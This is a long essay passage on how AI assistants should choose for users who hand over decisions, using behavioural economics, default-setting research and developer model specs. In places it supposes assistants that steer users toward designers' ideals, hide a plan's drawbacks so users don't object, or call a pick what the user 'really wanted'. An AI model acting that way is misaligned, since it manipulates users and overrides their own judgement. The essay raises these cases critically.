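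The argument for choice engines is mostly about what they could do. Sunstein asked ChatGPT to recommend a large dog and a mid-size car with good fuel economy, and he liked the answers, but that doesn't show that anyone's life went better. The engines also rely on information that a user who types "just pick" has declined to give. An engine that must guess her priorities faces the first danger.

*Paternalism after behavioral economics* (Sunstein, 2026) argues that the right degree of paternalism depends on how much people differ and whether they make mistakes. If nearly everyone makes the same mistake, the case for mandates and bans gets stronger. If people differ and also make mistakes, it is often better to steer them but let them opt out. If they differ but are informed and unbiased, they should be left alone. Health insurance probably belongs in the second group and lunch in the third,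 so an assistant could reasonably correct Dana's choice of plan but not her choice of noodle soup.

### When "as judged by themselves" has no single answer

Steering Dana towards what she would choose without mistakes assumes that she would still have a definite preference without them. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) dispute this assumption in *Preference Purification and the Inner Rational Agent*. They argue that economists who correct choices for bias are trying to recover the consistent preferences of a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell, and that psychology gives no reason to believe in this inner agent.

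Returning to the cafeteria example, they argue that a diner who wants whichever dessert comes first, cake or fruit, might still do so with unlimited attention, knowledge and self-control, because wanting cake on seeing it needn't involve any error of reasoning. Dana could be the same about her plan, wanting A if the assistant mentions her doctor first and C if it mentions the price first, even if she understands both descriptions perfectly. In that case, she has made no mistake for the assistant to correct and has no underlying true preference for it to find.

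An assistant can accept this objection and still correct some choices. Dana can be wrong about whether plan B covers her doctor even if she has no inner rational agent. In a 2018 reply to Sugden, Sunstein separates people who already have a clear preference, people who want help with self-control, and people who would be content with more than one outcome or whose preferences come from the steering itself. The standard "as judged by themselves" gives the assistant clear guidance for the first two groups but permits several picks for the third. If Dana would be content with either A or C, the assistant may still pick one, but it shouldn't tell her that the pick is what she really wanted.

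Corrections by AI also raise the question of who decides what counts as a mistake. Cosmos Institute's *Brave New Nudge*, a reply to *Liberal AI*, points out that a choice engine, which steers people towards what they would choose if they were informed and unbiased, has to define "unbiased". If it classes Dana's loyalty to her doctor as a bias, it will recommend C and describe C as what she wants on reflection, and she may believe it. The essay distinguishes agency, the capacity to get what you want, from autonomy, which includes setting the standards by which you judge your options. Dana could gain agency while losing some autonomy.

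Armstrong and Mindermann's result supports this objection, since no record of Dana's behaviour can show which of her choices are mistakes, and so somebody has to judge. Sunstein offers a partial answer when he discusses harm to other people. He suggests that an engine could show its rankings with and without that harm, so that users see what difference it makes. An assistant could do the same with its corrections and tell Dana that it picks C if her doctor doesn't matter much to her, and A otherwise. That would return the judgement about loyalty to her. This works only for corrections that the assistant can identify and state, and it might not be able to do that for a bias in how it describes the plans.

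Some choices also change the values by which the user will later judge them. Paul and Sunstein (2019) discuss this problem in *As Judged by Themselves*. Someone who has a child may come to care about things that meant little to her before, and someone who stays childless may become more attached to the life she has. Each may be glad of her choice by the values she ends up with. If the user would approve of either choice afterwards, an assistant can't decide between them by asking which one she would approve of.

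A health plan can change a user's preferences on a small scale. If plan C sends Dana to a new doctor, she may like the new one by December and find her loyalty to the old one a bit silly. If she stays in plan A, that loyalty may deepen over another year. The assistant can still compare what the plans cost her and whether they kept her healthy, so it has some basis for picking. When the choice is whether to have a child or move abroad, most of what matters may depend on who the user becomes. An assistant that settled such a choice by its own idea of a good life would be doing what libertarian paternalists promised to avoid. The assistant should instead help the user imagine the alternatives and leave the choice with her.

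### Steering and the limits of knowledge

Much steering works through flaws in how people decide, such as their tendency to stay with whatever comes first. In *To Nudge or Not to Nudge* (2010), Hausman and Welch argue that this reduces people's control over their own evaluation of the options, even when every option remains open. They don't object to giving people facts and arguments.

Defenders of steering reply that the options have to be arranged somehow and that even a random arrangement would influence people. When a user hands over the choice, as Dana does, defenders can also reply that she has chosen not to evaluate the plans, so an assistant that evaluates them for her takes away nothing she wanted to keep.

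But this covers only the pick itself. Suppose the assistant picks C and mentions in the last line of a long message that C doesn't include her doctor. It is relying on her to miss that fact and so not override the pick, and she never agreed to that. If it puts the same fact in the first line, she has what she needs to object. Hausman and Welch's argument therefore applies more to how the assistant should present C than to whether it may pick C.

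Rizzo and Whitman make a more practical objection, which applies even to a planner with the best intentions and methods. In *The Knowledge Problem of New Paternalism* (2009), they list what a planner would have to know to improve people's choices: what people truly prefer, how large their biases are, what they already do to control them, how the biases interact, and how people differ. For example, someone who neglects the future but also worries too much about rare disasters may buy about the right amount of insurance. An assistant that corrects only the neglect can make that person's choice worse.

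Dana may also have already allowed for her own habits. Suppose she knows that she puts off seeing doctors when she has to pay for each visit, so she chooses plan A for its low deductible. She overpays by $800 a year in expected cost, but an assistant that moves her to C undoes a sensible precaution.

The car market shows how hard it is to establish even a single bias. Besides the research on neglected fuel costs, Sunstein cites studies in which buyers respond strongly to petrol prices, and one in which a determined effort to inform them about fuel economy didn't change what they bought. These findings suggest that buyers already take fuel costs into account. In 2022 the US Environmental Protection Agency thought something was going wrong in this market but could not demonstrate what. An assistant looking at a few of Dana's renewals has much less evidence.

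Average results are a poor guide because people differ. Sunstein reports that calorie labels seem to change behaviour more among people without self-control problems than among people with them. Graphic warnings on sugary drinks have the same defect, and the average person in one large sample would have paid about $1 not to see them. Reports on home energy use save people money on average, but some households would pay to stop receiving them.

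A correction to Dana's plan could have a similarly mixed effect. Imagine 100 users who would all choose plan A. Sixty would choose it from habit and would gain $800 a year by switching to C. The other 40 would also save $800, but they would lose a doctor they value at $1,600 a year, leaving them $800 worse off. If the assistant picks C for everyone, the average gain is (60 × $800 − 40 × $800) ÷ 100 = $160. A company that checked only the average would report a success, even though the assistant had harmed 40 of the 100 users.

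Sunstein's answer to this problem is personalisation, which is a good answer when the assistant can tell the two kinds of user apart. It might know from Dana's messages how she feels about her doctor. But in *Brave New World*, Sunstein also raises the possibility that algorithms might have too little information about a person's tastes and values, citing Rizzo and Whitman's 2020 book, *Escaping Paternalism*. Their objection is weakest for plain errors of fact, since the assistant can look up which doctors a plan covers without understanding Dana's psychology.

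### The user's ideals and other people's

An assistant could avoid some of these problems by aiming at what the user wishes she wanted. Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023) tested this idea in *Tailoring Recommendation Algorithms to Ideal Preferences Makes Users Better Off*, using a preregistered experiment with 6,488 participants. They built and compared systems that personalised recommendations in real time, based on either people's actual preferences or their ideal ones.

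People who received recommendations based on their ideals clicked somewhat less, so a company that counted only clicks would have preferred the other system. But these people felt better off, and more of them thought their time well spent. They were also willing to pay more for the service, more likely to say they would use it again, and more convinced that the company had their interests at heart.

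This is the best evidence that steering can please people when it follows their own standard, and it comes from a large sample. It isn't evidence about long-run interests, because the researchers measured how people felt about a brief experience, not whether their lives had improved a year later. The systems also had information about people's ideals, which a user who types "just pick" may never have described. Clicks and purchases won't reveal those ideals, since people often fail to act on them.

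An assistant can also serve a user badly by aiming at her ideals, even sincere ones. Dana would ideally go to the gym three times a week, so an assistant that aims at her ideal preferences may pick plan B. She will then visit the gym twice and pay $1,400 more than she would have with C. To act on an ideal, the assistant also has to predict whether the user will live up to it.

The problem is worse when the ideals are not the user's own. In *What Motivates Paternalism?*, Ambuehl, Bernheim and Ockenfels (2021) studied how people intervene in others' choices. Some participants, the "choice architects", decided which combinations of earlier and later payments other participants could choose from. The architects often removed the impatient options, such as a smaller payment sooner, even when they could have given advice instead. They believed that removing these options would help the choosers.

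The architects acted as if they wanted others to live up to the architects' own aspirations. They removed impatient options even when every payment lay in the future, so the usual justification, that money available today tempts people, can't explain what they did. They didn't mainly remove options that they themselves would have struggled to resist. Their decisions in the laboratory also predicted whether they supported real paternalistic policies.

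These architects were ordinary people dealing with small sets of payments, and no AI developers or AI assistants took part. Still, people write the rules for assistants and judge their answers in training. If those people believe that a prudent person saves money, an assistant could learn to treat saving as Dana's long-run interest and pick C, and everyone involved would think they were helping her. Sunstein's warnings about designers focus on the greedy and the badly informed, but this experiment is a reason to watch well-meaning designers too.

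### What developers tell their assistants to do

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic uses to train Claude, lists five things Claude should consider about the people it helps: their immediate desires, their deeper goals, the standards they take for granted, their right to decide matters within their own lives, and their well-being. Well-being includes a user's long-term flourishing, but Claude should care about it "without being paternalistic or dishonest".

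The document has no formula for weighing flourishing against the user's right to decide. Askell and colleagues generally prefer good judgement to strict rules, because rules fail in situations nobody foresaw. Claude should draw on what people have long understood about being a good presence in someone's life, to avoid imposing its own idea of the good. For example, people tend to see flattery and manipulation as harmful and moralising as disrespectful. That would stop Claude from lecturing Dana about her gym attendance, but it doesn't determine whether her doctor is worth $800.

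Two of its instructions apply to handovers. Claude shouldn't make too many assumptions about what a user "really" wants, and should ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous. Claude should also accept only reliance that the user would endorse on reflection. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it. Dana may not want to learn about deductibles either, in which case Claude can just pick. But if she had said in January that she wanted to get better at managing money, a short explanation would serve her better than a bare answer.

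OpenAI has been more wary of letting its models act on a view of what is good. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that benefiting humanity is the company's goal, not one for its models to pursue on their own. If OpenAI trained its models to decide which instructions to obey according to the company's view of what is good for society, it would be settling moral questions for a great many people. The same argument applies equally to a company's view of what is good for Dana.

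OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025) allowed an assistant to consider a user's long-term goals and politely object to a request that seemed against her interests, but required it to respect her final decision. The assistant could not act outside the scope she had agreed to, even if doing so seemed best for her. When her intent was unclear, it was to make a safe guess and state its assumptions, taking particular care over harm that can't be undone. It was also to assume that she had roughly the preferences of an average, reasonable person, plus a weak preference for things like self-actualisation and truth.

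Those rules probably lead to plan A for Dana. A reasonable person who can find only $6,000 would want to avoid a $10,400 year, and she can't leave C until the next enrolment period. The assistant would tell her what it had assumed, and would not enrol her unless she had authorised it. The same rules barred models from pursuing revenue for OpenAI or other AI companies. In one example, a user who is short of money asks about upgrading from the free version of ChatGPT, and a good answer is that the free version may be enough. This partly answers Sunstein's worry about self-interested designers, but an insurer that built its own assistant would have a different interest.

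OpenAI has since revised its rules, most recently reorganising them on 29 October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* gives one reason for theRevision, which is that models increasingly take consequential actions and need judgement when their instructions don't cover a situation. The five core values are now faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that faithfulness is the foundation and that OpenAI describes it as helping people pursue what matters to them. A new subsection explains how a model should use conversations and memories to understand a user's preferences.

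Supporting human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. An assistant that took this too far could answer "just pick one" with a lesson on insurance. But OpenAI made support for human agency a default, and it describes defaults as starting points that users can override. Dana's request should presumably override this one.

The references to care and agency bring OpenAI's wording closer to Anthropic's, though the practical difference from the previous version may be small. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) judged the new and old texts similar in philosophy and in practice, and complained that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in hard cases. Dana's choice between $800 and her doctor is one such hard case.

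In *Desired behaviour for AI advising humans on important decisions* (2026), a researcher at the research organisation Forethought drafts rules that treat the assistant as an advisor and leave the decision to the user. If the user asks for a recommendation and the assistant has enough context, it should give one. If the stakes are unusually high, it can first ask whether the user should be deciding so quickly, alone or with so little information. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini tended instead to start on a detailed analysis, even when they lacked the context to do it well.

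In one sample conversation that resembles a handover, an executive at an AI company must divide computing power among several teams. The assistant questions the process, and the executive replies that there's no time for a longer one. The assistant accepts this and recommends more computing power for the AI safety team, but says that its advice rests partly on a view about what is good for society. An assistant could similarly warn Dana once that she is about to commit to a plan for a year. If she repeats "just pick", it could pick C and admit that it gives more weight to savings than she might.

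Forethought suggests that an assistant decide whether to challenge a user by asking whether she would thank it for doing so, now or in hindsight. This test again relies on reported satisfaction, so it raises the same questions about when to ask her. The author spent only a couple of days on the draft and calls its conclusions very tentative. Its scenarios involve important decisions by people such as chief executives and legislative aides, who asked for advice and were willing to discuss it, while Dana may not be willing to discuss hers.

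All these documents state what a developer or researcher wants an assistant to do. They aren't evidence of what assistants do, and OpenAI writes that its models don't yet fully follow its rules.

### Following the norms of an assistant

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan et al., 2024) argues that an AI system serving someone in a particular role should meet the standards appropriate for that role. A general-purpose assistant should therefore be a good assistant, which is not the same as fulfilling one individual's preferences or following everything humans consider right.

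They think training already works this way to some extent. When people compare two answers in reinforcement learning from human feedback, they usually apply criteria such as harmlessness rather than report which answer they would enjoy receiving. The resulting "preferences" come from a standard, so the developer might as well state it and argue about it openly.

Such standards might resemble those of a good insurance broker, who finds out about the client's circumstances, doesn't sell her a plan she can't afford, points out serious drawbacks and discloses any commission. The broker doesn't need to predict which plan the client would have chosen alone, or to have a theory of the good life.

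An assistant that followed these norms would reject plan C for Dana because a bad year would leave her $4,400 in debt. It would reject B because it costs $600 more than A, mostly for extras she never asked for. It would pick A and tell her why. Her past choices also point to A, but the broker's reasons would hold even if she had always bought the cheapest plan.

Role norms are especially useful when a user's preferences are incomplete or likely to change, which *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* identifies as the cases that raise the most pressing questions. The assistant can check whether Dana can afford a plan even if she has never thought about deductibles. The role also has clear limits. A broker who moved a client to a cheaper plan to teach her thrift would be a bad broker, even if thrift were good for her.

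But brokers work within norms that clients, courts and regulators have shaped over a long time. Nobody has yet settled the norms for an assistant that both orders lunch and picks a health plan. For now, the companies that build assistants largely write those norms, so their own ideals can influence them, as the choice architects' ideals did.

The norms also leave some choices open. If Dana had $15,000 in savings, she could afford a bad year in plan A or plan C, so a broker could properly recommend either. To choose between them, the assistant would have to go back to what it knows about how much she values her doctor.

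## Choosing for a user about whom little is known

Suppose Dana installed the assistant this morning. It has no record of her past choices, and she has sent it only the three offers and the words "just pick one". Anything it assumed about her doctor or savings would be a guess based on people in general.

The assistant can't tell her apart from any other new user who sends the same message, so if 10,000 strangers paste in these three offers, it has to choose one plan for all of them. An employer has much the same problem with new staff who never return the pension form. Economists have measured how such staff respond to a default and worked out which default is best for a group whose members want different things.

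### How strongly defaults hold people

Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues (2019), in *When and why defaults influence decisions*, pooled 58 data sets with 73,675 participants. Each compared people who had to opt in to something with people who had to opt out of it. Making an option the default raised its uptake by 0.68 standard deviations on average (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.83). For yes-or-no choices, uptake rose by about 27 percentage points.

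The results varied widely around the average. Of the 58, 46 were positive and statistically significant, ten showed no clear effect, and in two, people were less likely to choose an option when it was the default. Effects were larger in choices about buying things, which make up most handovers, and smaller in environmental choices.

Researchers usually give three explanations for why people stay with a default:

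- Endorsement: people read the default as a recommendation from whoever set it.
- Ease: staying takes less effort than changing.
- Endowment: people feel that they already have the default, so they judge other options by what they would give up.

Two trained coders rated how strongly each study's design would trigger each mechanism. Defaults had larger effects where endorsement or endowment was strong, but ease made no significant difference. Few of the studies varied effort much, so effort may still matter. Real institutions do vary it. Chile, for example, once let people opt out of organ donation by ticking a box, and later required a notarised statement. The coders also had to guess what participants were thinking from descriptions of the studies.

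Endorsement is probably the strongest of the three when a user hands over a choice. An employee may wonder why the company chose 3% of pay, but Dana asked for a pick and will naturally take it as advice.

The figure of 0.68 is less trustworthy if researchers left their failures unpublished. When Jachimowicz and colleagues checked, they found signs that studies with larger effects were missing, which would make 0.68 too low, but they warned that such checks are unreliable when results vary this much. In *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022) reanalysed a collection of studies on nudges in general, and their correction reduced the average effect from 0.43 to 0.04. For "structure" nudges, the category that contains defaults, the corrected average was 0.12. The evidence for any effect in this category was inconclusive, though it leaned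 towards one when they used only the most precise result from each study.

Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) objects that an average near zero doesn't mean that nudges do nothing. In the same collection, 91% of the estimates were positive. The correction assumes that true effects are spread symmetrically around their average, which implies that many nudges backfired and that nobody published the results. The data fit equally well with most nudges doing little and a few doing a lot. Maier and colleagues also found that effects varied and accepted that some nudges might work.

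Neither reanalysis looks at defaults alone. Pension records are better evidence because they cover all new staff at a firm and the choices involve real money.

### What pension defaults changed

Four economists review their own research in *Influencing Retirement Savings Decisions with Automatic Enrollment and Related Tools* (Beshears, Choi and colleagues, 2024). At one large American company, automatic enrolment raised participation in the pension plan from 37% to 86% among staff who had been there for three to 15 months. Nearly two-thirds of the automatically enrolled staff had changed neither their contribution rate nor their investments.

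Another employer raised its default saving rate from 3% of pay to 6%. The share of staff saving exactly 3% fell from 28% to 4%, and the share saving exactly 6% rose from 24% to 49%. Many of them were evidently saving whatever the default was. A default can also reduce saving, since some people who would have chosen a higher rate settle for the default.

Automatic enrolment affects long-run savings much less than it affects enrolment. In *Smaller than We Thought?*, Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2024) studied nine firms that introduced automatic enrolment, automatic yearly increases in contributions, or both. They compared about 62,000 people who joined in the year after the change with about 56,000 who joined in the year before. The table shows how their estimate changed for the four firms that introduced only automatic enrolment.

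| What the estimate includes | Extra saving, in percentage points of pay |
|---|---|
| First year with the company | 2.2 |
| First five years, as other staff catch up | 1.8 |
| Also employer contributions that people lose by leaving early | 1.5 |
| Also withdrawals when people leave | 0.6 |

Automatic increases also fell short of expectations. Earlier research had suggested that about 85% of staff would accept them, but in 21 plans only 43% accepted the first one. Choukhmane's *Default Options and Retirement Saving Dynamics* (2025) used data from more than 100 American plans and a British survey, and similarly found that much of the gain from automatic enrolment had faded after three years.

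These results are for savings, which people can top up later or withdraw. A withdrawal isn't necessarily a failure, since someone between jobs may badly need the money. Dana can't make up for a year in the wrong health plan the way a saver can top up an account. But the studies are a good reason not to judge a pick by how many users accept it in the first week.

People also switch away from a default that is clearly wrong for them. Beshears, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic Enrollment with a 12% Default Contribution Rate*, studied a British firm that enrolled new staff at 12% of pay. The firm matched only contributions above 12%, so anyone who stayed at the default got no matching money. After a year, 25% of staff were still at the default, compared with roughly half in plans with lower defaults.

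The same staff were much less likely to change their investments, and 66% kept the default investment for the whole year. Perhaps they knew roughly how much they could afford to save but knew little about how to invest it, or perhaps the default suited them. If the first explanation is right, an assistant can expect users to correct the parts of a pick that they understand. Dana would quickly notice a premium she couldn't afford, but she might not notice a bad deductible until she was ill.

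Those who stayed at 12% earned about a third less than their contribution rate would suggest. They are unlikely to have stayed because 12% suited them, since the lower earners who left moved further from 12% than the higher earners did. The researchers conclude that people on low incomes face higher barriers to making an active choice. The study covered only one firm and had no comparison group, but it suggests that a poor default may harm low earners most.

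### The planner's problem

If many people will keep whatever they get, somebody has to work out which option does the least harm. Goldin and Reck (2020), in *Optimal Defaults with Normative Ambiguity*, set out this problem in a general form. In a slightly simplified version, the planner chooses the default d that minimises:

L(d) = Σ loss(i, d) over users who keep d + Σ π × γ over users who override it

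Here loss(i, d) is how much worse default d is for user i than her favourite option, in dollars. The symbol γ (gamma) is the as-if cost, which is how much leaving a default would have to cost people to explain their behaviour, whether or not they really bear that cost. A user overrides the default when loss(i, d) exceeds γ. The symbol π (pi) is the share of the as-if cost, from 0 to 1, that is real. The formula measures losses against what each user would choose for herself, so it comes close to the standard "as judged by themselves".

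Suppose 100 new users ask the assistant to set up a savings plan and say nothing else. Twenty want to save 2% of their pay, 60 want 6% and 20 want 10%. Each percentage point away from what a user wants costs her $20, and she acts as if overriding the assistant's choice would cost $100, so she will accept a rate up to five points off.

With a default of 6%, the 40 users who want something else are each four percentage points from their preferred rate and lose $80. Nobody overrides the default, because $80 is less than $100, so the total loss is 40 × $80 = $3,200. If the assistant makes everyone choose instead, all 100 users get the rate they want, but each bears the real part of the $100. If π is the fraction that is real, the total loss is $10,000 × π.

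| Real share of the as-if cost | Total loss with a default of 6% | Total loss with active choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $3,200 | $0 |
| 10% | $3,200 | $1,000 |
| 32% | $3,200 | $3,200 |
| 50% | $3,200 | $5,000 |
| 100% | $3,200 | $10,000 |

Active choice is better only if the real share is below 32%. The assistant can't find the real share by watching what people do. With a default of 6%, all 100 users keep that rate in every row of the table, whether changing it would take them an afternoon or they never thought of it.

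The two arrangements also harm different people. The default costs the 60 typical users nothing and the 40 atypical users $80 each, while active choice costs everyone $50. At a real share of 50%, the default is better for the group, but the atypical users would still rather choose.

### Central defaults, offset defaults and active choice

Active choice worked at an American financial firm studied by Carroll, Choi and colleagues (2009) in *Optimal Defaults and Active Decisions*. The firm used to give new staff 30 days to return a form saying whether they wanted to join its pension plan. Staff faced no penalty for ignoring the form, but only 5% did, probably because it came in a packet with legally required forms.

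In November 1997 the firm switched to a telephone system, and anyone who did nothing stayed out of the plan. Three months after joining the firm, staff who had received the form were 28 percentage points more likely to be in the plan than those who had to phone. The telephone group took two and a half years to catch up. The firm made other changes at the same time, but most of them made the plan more attractive, so the form may have had an even larger effect.

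Carroll and colleagues then built a model to find out when an employer should do this. Each worker starts at the default rate, and changing it is more of a hassle in busy weeks than in quiet ones. She can change it now or wait for a quieter week. While she waits, she loses an amount proportional to the square of the gap between the default and the rate she wants. A little waiting is sensible, but a worker who gives too much weight to today's hassle waits too long.

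Workers suffer most from procrastination when their best option is moderately far from the default. The default harms them, but never enough in any one week to make them act. They would be better off with a default so bad that they changed it immediately.

There are three possible solutions, depending on how much people procrastinate and how much they differ:

| Best arrangement | When it is best |
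|---|---|
| Central default, in the middle of what people want | People want similar things and don't procrastinate much |
| Offset default, towards one end of the range | People want very different things and don't procrastinate much |
| Active choice | People procrastinate severely, or they procrastinate moderately and want very different things |

The savings example shows how an offset default works. Suppose the plan accepts fractions of a percentage point and the assistant sets the default at 4.9%. Users who want 10% would lose $102 by staying 5.1 points away, so they override. Those who want 2% lose $58 each and those who want 6% lose $22 each. The total is $2,480 + $2,000 × π. At a real share of 35%, the total is $3,180, compared with $3,200 for the central default and $3,500 for active choice.

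Some off-centre default beats both alternatives when the real share is between about 20% and 40%. The 32% threshold therefore holds only if the plan takes whole percentages, as many do.

An assistant shouldn't copy this trick. An offset default makes the group better off by giving some members a pick bad enough to provoke them into choosing for themselves. A user who asked for a good pick could rightly object to that, and the trick would fail completely if she trusted the assistant and didn't check the pick.

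The model also assumes that workers know what they want. Carroll and colleagues point out that a default is better when the planner knows more than the people choosing, and they would use one for investments even at a firm that made staff choose their contribution rate. Many users who ask an assistant to pick their health plan likewise know less than the assistant does.

### How much of the as-if cost is real

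Several explanations of why people keep defaults fit the same behaviour, but Goldin and Reck show that each implies a different share of the as-if cost is real. If people stay because changing would take real effort, all of the cost is real. If they overestimate the effort, only part of the cost is real. If they never thought about changing, or are irrationally attached to the status quo, none of it is.

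*Why Do Defaults Affect Behavior?* (Blumenstock, Callen and Ghani, 2018) reports a field experiment in Afghanistan that randomly assigned employees to different versions of a savings account linked to their salary. Enrolling people by default raised participation by 40 percentage points, as much as offering to match half of what they saved. Further tests pointed mainly to the mental effort of thinking through savings plans and to people's tendency to give too much weight to the present. This suggests that people stay with defaults partly because deciding takes real effort and partly because this bias makes the effort seem larger than it is.

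Goldin and Reck prove that when the members of a group don't all want the same thing, a planner who could require active choice can't identify the best policy without taking some view of the real share. Making everyone choose is the best policy if that share is low enough and the worst if it is high enough.

They then applied their model to a firm that matched half of what its staff saved, up to 6% of pay. For an employee on the median salary of $40,000, the average as-if cost of leaving the default was $2,028. Active choice was best if less than 8% of that, about $162, was real. At $19 an hour, $162 is more than eight hours spent on the decision. Filling in the form usually takes less than an hour, and although comparing the options takes longer, they think active choice was probably better.

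But a planner who is unsure should be careful with active choice, because it can lead to much larger losses. At this firm, a default of 6% cost staff between 0.4% and 0.5% of their pay whatever the real share was, while active choice cost them from 0% to 4.4%. If every real share from 0% to 100% were equally likely, the expected loss would be 0.4% of pay with the default and 2.3% with active choice. Similarly, in the savings example, the default always costs $3,200, while active choice would cost $5,000 on average.

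Even the as-if cost is hard to pin down. Choukhmane estimates the cost of switching at only about $250, and explains that earlier estimates ran into the thousands because they didn't allow for people who save nothing now and make up for it later. Goldin and Reck cite two studies of switching costs, often in health insurance, in which accounting for inattention lowered the estimates from thousands of dollars to hundreds.

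### Minimising overrides

In 2003, Thaler and Sunstein proposed setting the default to the option that the fewest people will reject. In *Optimal Default Options*, Bernheim and Mueller Gastell (2020) worked out when this rule is right for a population in which people differ in their tastes, their biases and the burden of overriding the default implied by their behavior. Their results are exact only as the burden of overriding approaches zero, but simulations suggest the results are a decent guide for larger burdens too.

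A person who keeps the default avoids the real cost of overriding it, but she usually ends up with something a little different from what she wanted. The most she will put up with is a loss equal to her as-if cost. If losses grow with the square of distance and tastes vary smoothly, people who keep the default lose one-third of that maximum on average. The net benefit when one more person keeps the default is therefore:

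benefit = real cost of overriding − as-if cost ÷ 3

With an as-if cost of $90 and a real share of 50%, the benefit is $45 − $30 = $15, so the planner should want few overrides. With a real share of 20%, the benefit is $18 − $30 = −$12, so the planner should want many. The rule reverses at a real share of one-third. This is close to the 32% in the savings example only by coincidence, because the 32% depends on invented numbers.

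Because people differ, the planner should weight each person by this benefit instead of counting everyone equally. A simple count is good enough if people's tastes are unrelated to how biased they are or how hard they find it to override the default. The British firm's low earners may be an exception. They probably wanted rates well below 12%, but they were slower to leave the default, so a count of overrides would understate how badly it suited them.

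When there are only a few separate options, such as three health plans, and overriding the default is easy, the people who keep it are those who prefer it anyway, so they lose nothing by staying. The planner should then minimise overrides, giving more weight to people who find overriding hard, even if most of the as-if cost of overriding is a mistake. If all an assistant knows about Dana is that most people similar to her would keep plan A, it should pick plan A.

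The savings example also has only three favourite rates, but users there accept an $80 loss because overriding the default seems to cost $100. If the as-if cost were $50, the 40 users who want 2% or 10% would override, and the other 60 would already have what they want. The total loss would be 40 × $50 × π = $2,000 × π, compared with $5,000 × π for active choice. The 6% default would then have the lower loss at any real share above zero, and its loss would never exceed $2,000. Making overrides cheaper can therefore help users more than finding a better default.

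All this assumes that people choose well, and the case for active choice is much weaker if they don't. Goldin and Reck calculate that if the firm's employees saved about 7% too little on average when choosing for themselves, making them choose could not be the best policy, even if none of the as-if cost was real.

A planner who thinks people save too little may also want a higher default, but how much higher depends on how strongly people tend to stick with the default. With the large as-if costs of opting out that Goldin and Reck estimated, a planner who was worried enough about undersaving would set the default at the plan's maximum of 15%. Bernheim and Mueller Gastell, who assume small costs, find that even a very worried planner should set a default closer to what people want, because most people would opt out of one that was far too high.

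### How far a handover resembles a default

The most obvious difference between Dana and a new employee is that she asked for the pick. An employee who keeps a default may never have noticed it, but Dana knew she had a choice and declined to make it, so at least some of her reluctance probably reflects a real burden. That strengthens the case for picking something rather than asking her to choose again, although a single question might still be worth her time.

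The user may also never see the alternatives. An employee who reads a pension form can see that other rates exist and can roughly imagine saving 8% instead of 6%. Dana can compare the three offers she pasted in, but if she asks for a hotel in Lisbon, the assistant may search 400 and show her one. The theory assumes that a user overrides a pick when it is bad enough for her, which requires her to know what she is missing. If 95% of users accept the hotel, that could be because it is an excellent choice or because they had nothing to compare it with.

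Dana can correct the assistant by typing "take B instead", without finding a form or phoning anyone, so her as-if cost may be a few dollars rather than a few hundred. If so, the assistant can safely pick what most people want and let the others object, provided they can see what it chose. This advantage disappears once the assistant has enrolled her for the year.

It is also unclear which population the assistant should have in mind. Most of its evidence about what people want comes from those who chose for themselves, and people who type "just pick" may be different. The same difficulty arises with pensions. Only active choosers reveal which contribution rate they prefer, so Goldin and Reck had to assume that preferences were unrelated to as-if costs. If people who ask an assistant to pick their health plan tend to have less savings than people who compare plans carefully, the plan most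 popular with the second group could be too risky for the first.

An assistant can learn more about its users than an employer usually does. Carroll and colleagues note that employers rarely tailor pension defaults to individuals, partly because they worry about the legal consequences. An assistant may know a user's age or country, or notice that she mentioned a child. In the savings example, one fact that reliably identified the 20 users who want 2% would halve the total loss, from $3,200 to $1,600.

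### One pick for millions of people

Pension defaults usually differ from company to company, but a popular assistant can give the same default to a large part of a country. Suppose that 10 million people, roughly the number who soon signed up for Muse, have the tastes in the savings example and ask one assistant for a savings rate. If it picks 7% instead of 6%, the loss per 100 users rises from $3,200 to $4,400, which is $12 more per user and $120 million in total.

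If thousands of employers each set their own default, some will guess too high and others too low, and researchers can compare the results. Much of the evidence in this section exists because firms chose different defaults or changed them. If a single model gives everyone 7%, researchers can't make that comparison.

A pick can also be right for each user and still harm other people. Bernheim and Mueller Gastell mention research in which better individual choices made adverse selection worse, meaning that healthy and sick people sorted themselves into different insurance plans. If an assistant correctly moves a million healthy users from plan A to plan C, plan A keeps its sicker members, so its costs per member rise and its premium goes up. Dana, who needs her doctor, then pays more for plan A.

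Something similar happens when supply is limited. If an assistant sends everyone who wants dinner in a small town to the same restaurant, most of them won't get a table. Sellers would also have a strong reason to compete for the assistant's recommendation instead of the customer's approval. A hotel that becomes the usual pick for strangers gains thousands of guests who never compared it with anything, while a slightly less popular hotel may get none.

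An assistant could vary its picks on purpose, because agents that know nothing about a person already tend to choose popular things. For savings, picking 2%, 6% and 10% at random in the proportions in which users want them would cost users at least $3,840 per 100 people, which is $6.40 more per person than giving everyone 6%. Users who asked for a good pick would bear that extra loss for the sake of an experiment or a healthier market. Random variety is easier to justify for restaurants, where spreading people out helps the diners. For savings, it would be better to get variety by learning more about each user.

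Who should decide these defaults is a political question as well as a technical one. In the United States, a 2022 law requires most new workplace pension plans to enrol staff automatically. Legislators passed it in public and can amend it. When an assistant effectively sets a savings rate for millions of people, the rate may be a product of its training that nobody at the company chose.

Companies could at least test what their assistants pick when they know nothing about the user. They could give each new model the most common requests to make a high-stakes choice, publish the picks, and report when an update changes them. A regulator could then check whether an assistant favours the company's business partners, or whether the health plan it usually picks would bankrupt someone with little savings. Neither the company nor the regulator would have to decide which plan is best for everyone.

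## What repeated handovers do to the user's own preferences

If Dana hands over every choice for a year, her assistant will have a long record of her lunches, films and hotels, but they will all be the assistant's own picks. Her tastes may also have changed in the meantime.

### How choosing changes liking

In 1956, the psychologist Jack Brehm asked people to rate household goods, choose between two they had rated about equally, and then rate the goods again. The second time, they rated the item they had chosen higher and the one they had rejected lower.

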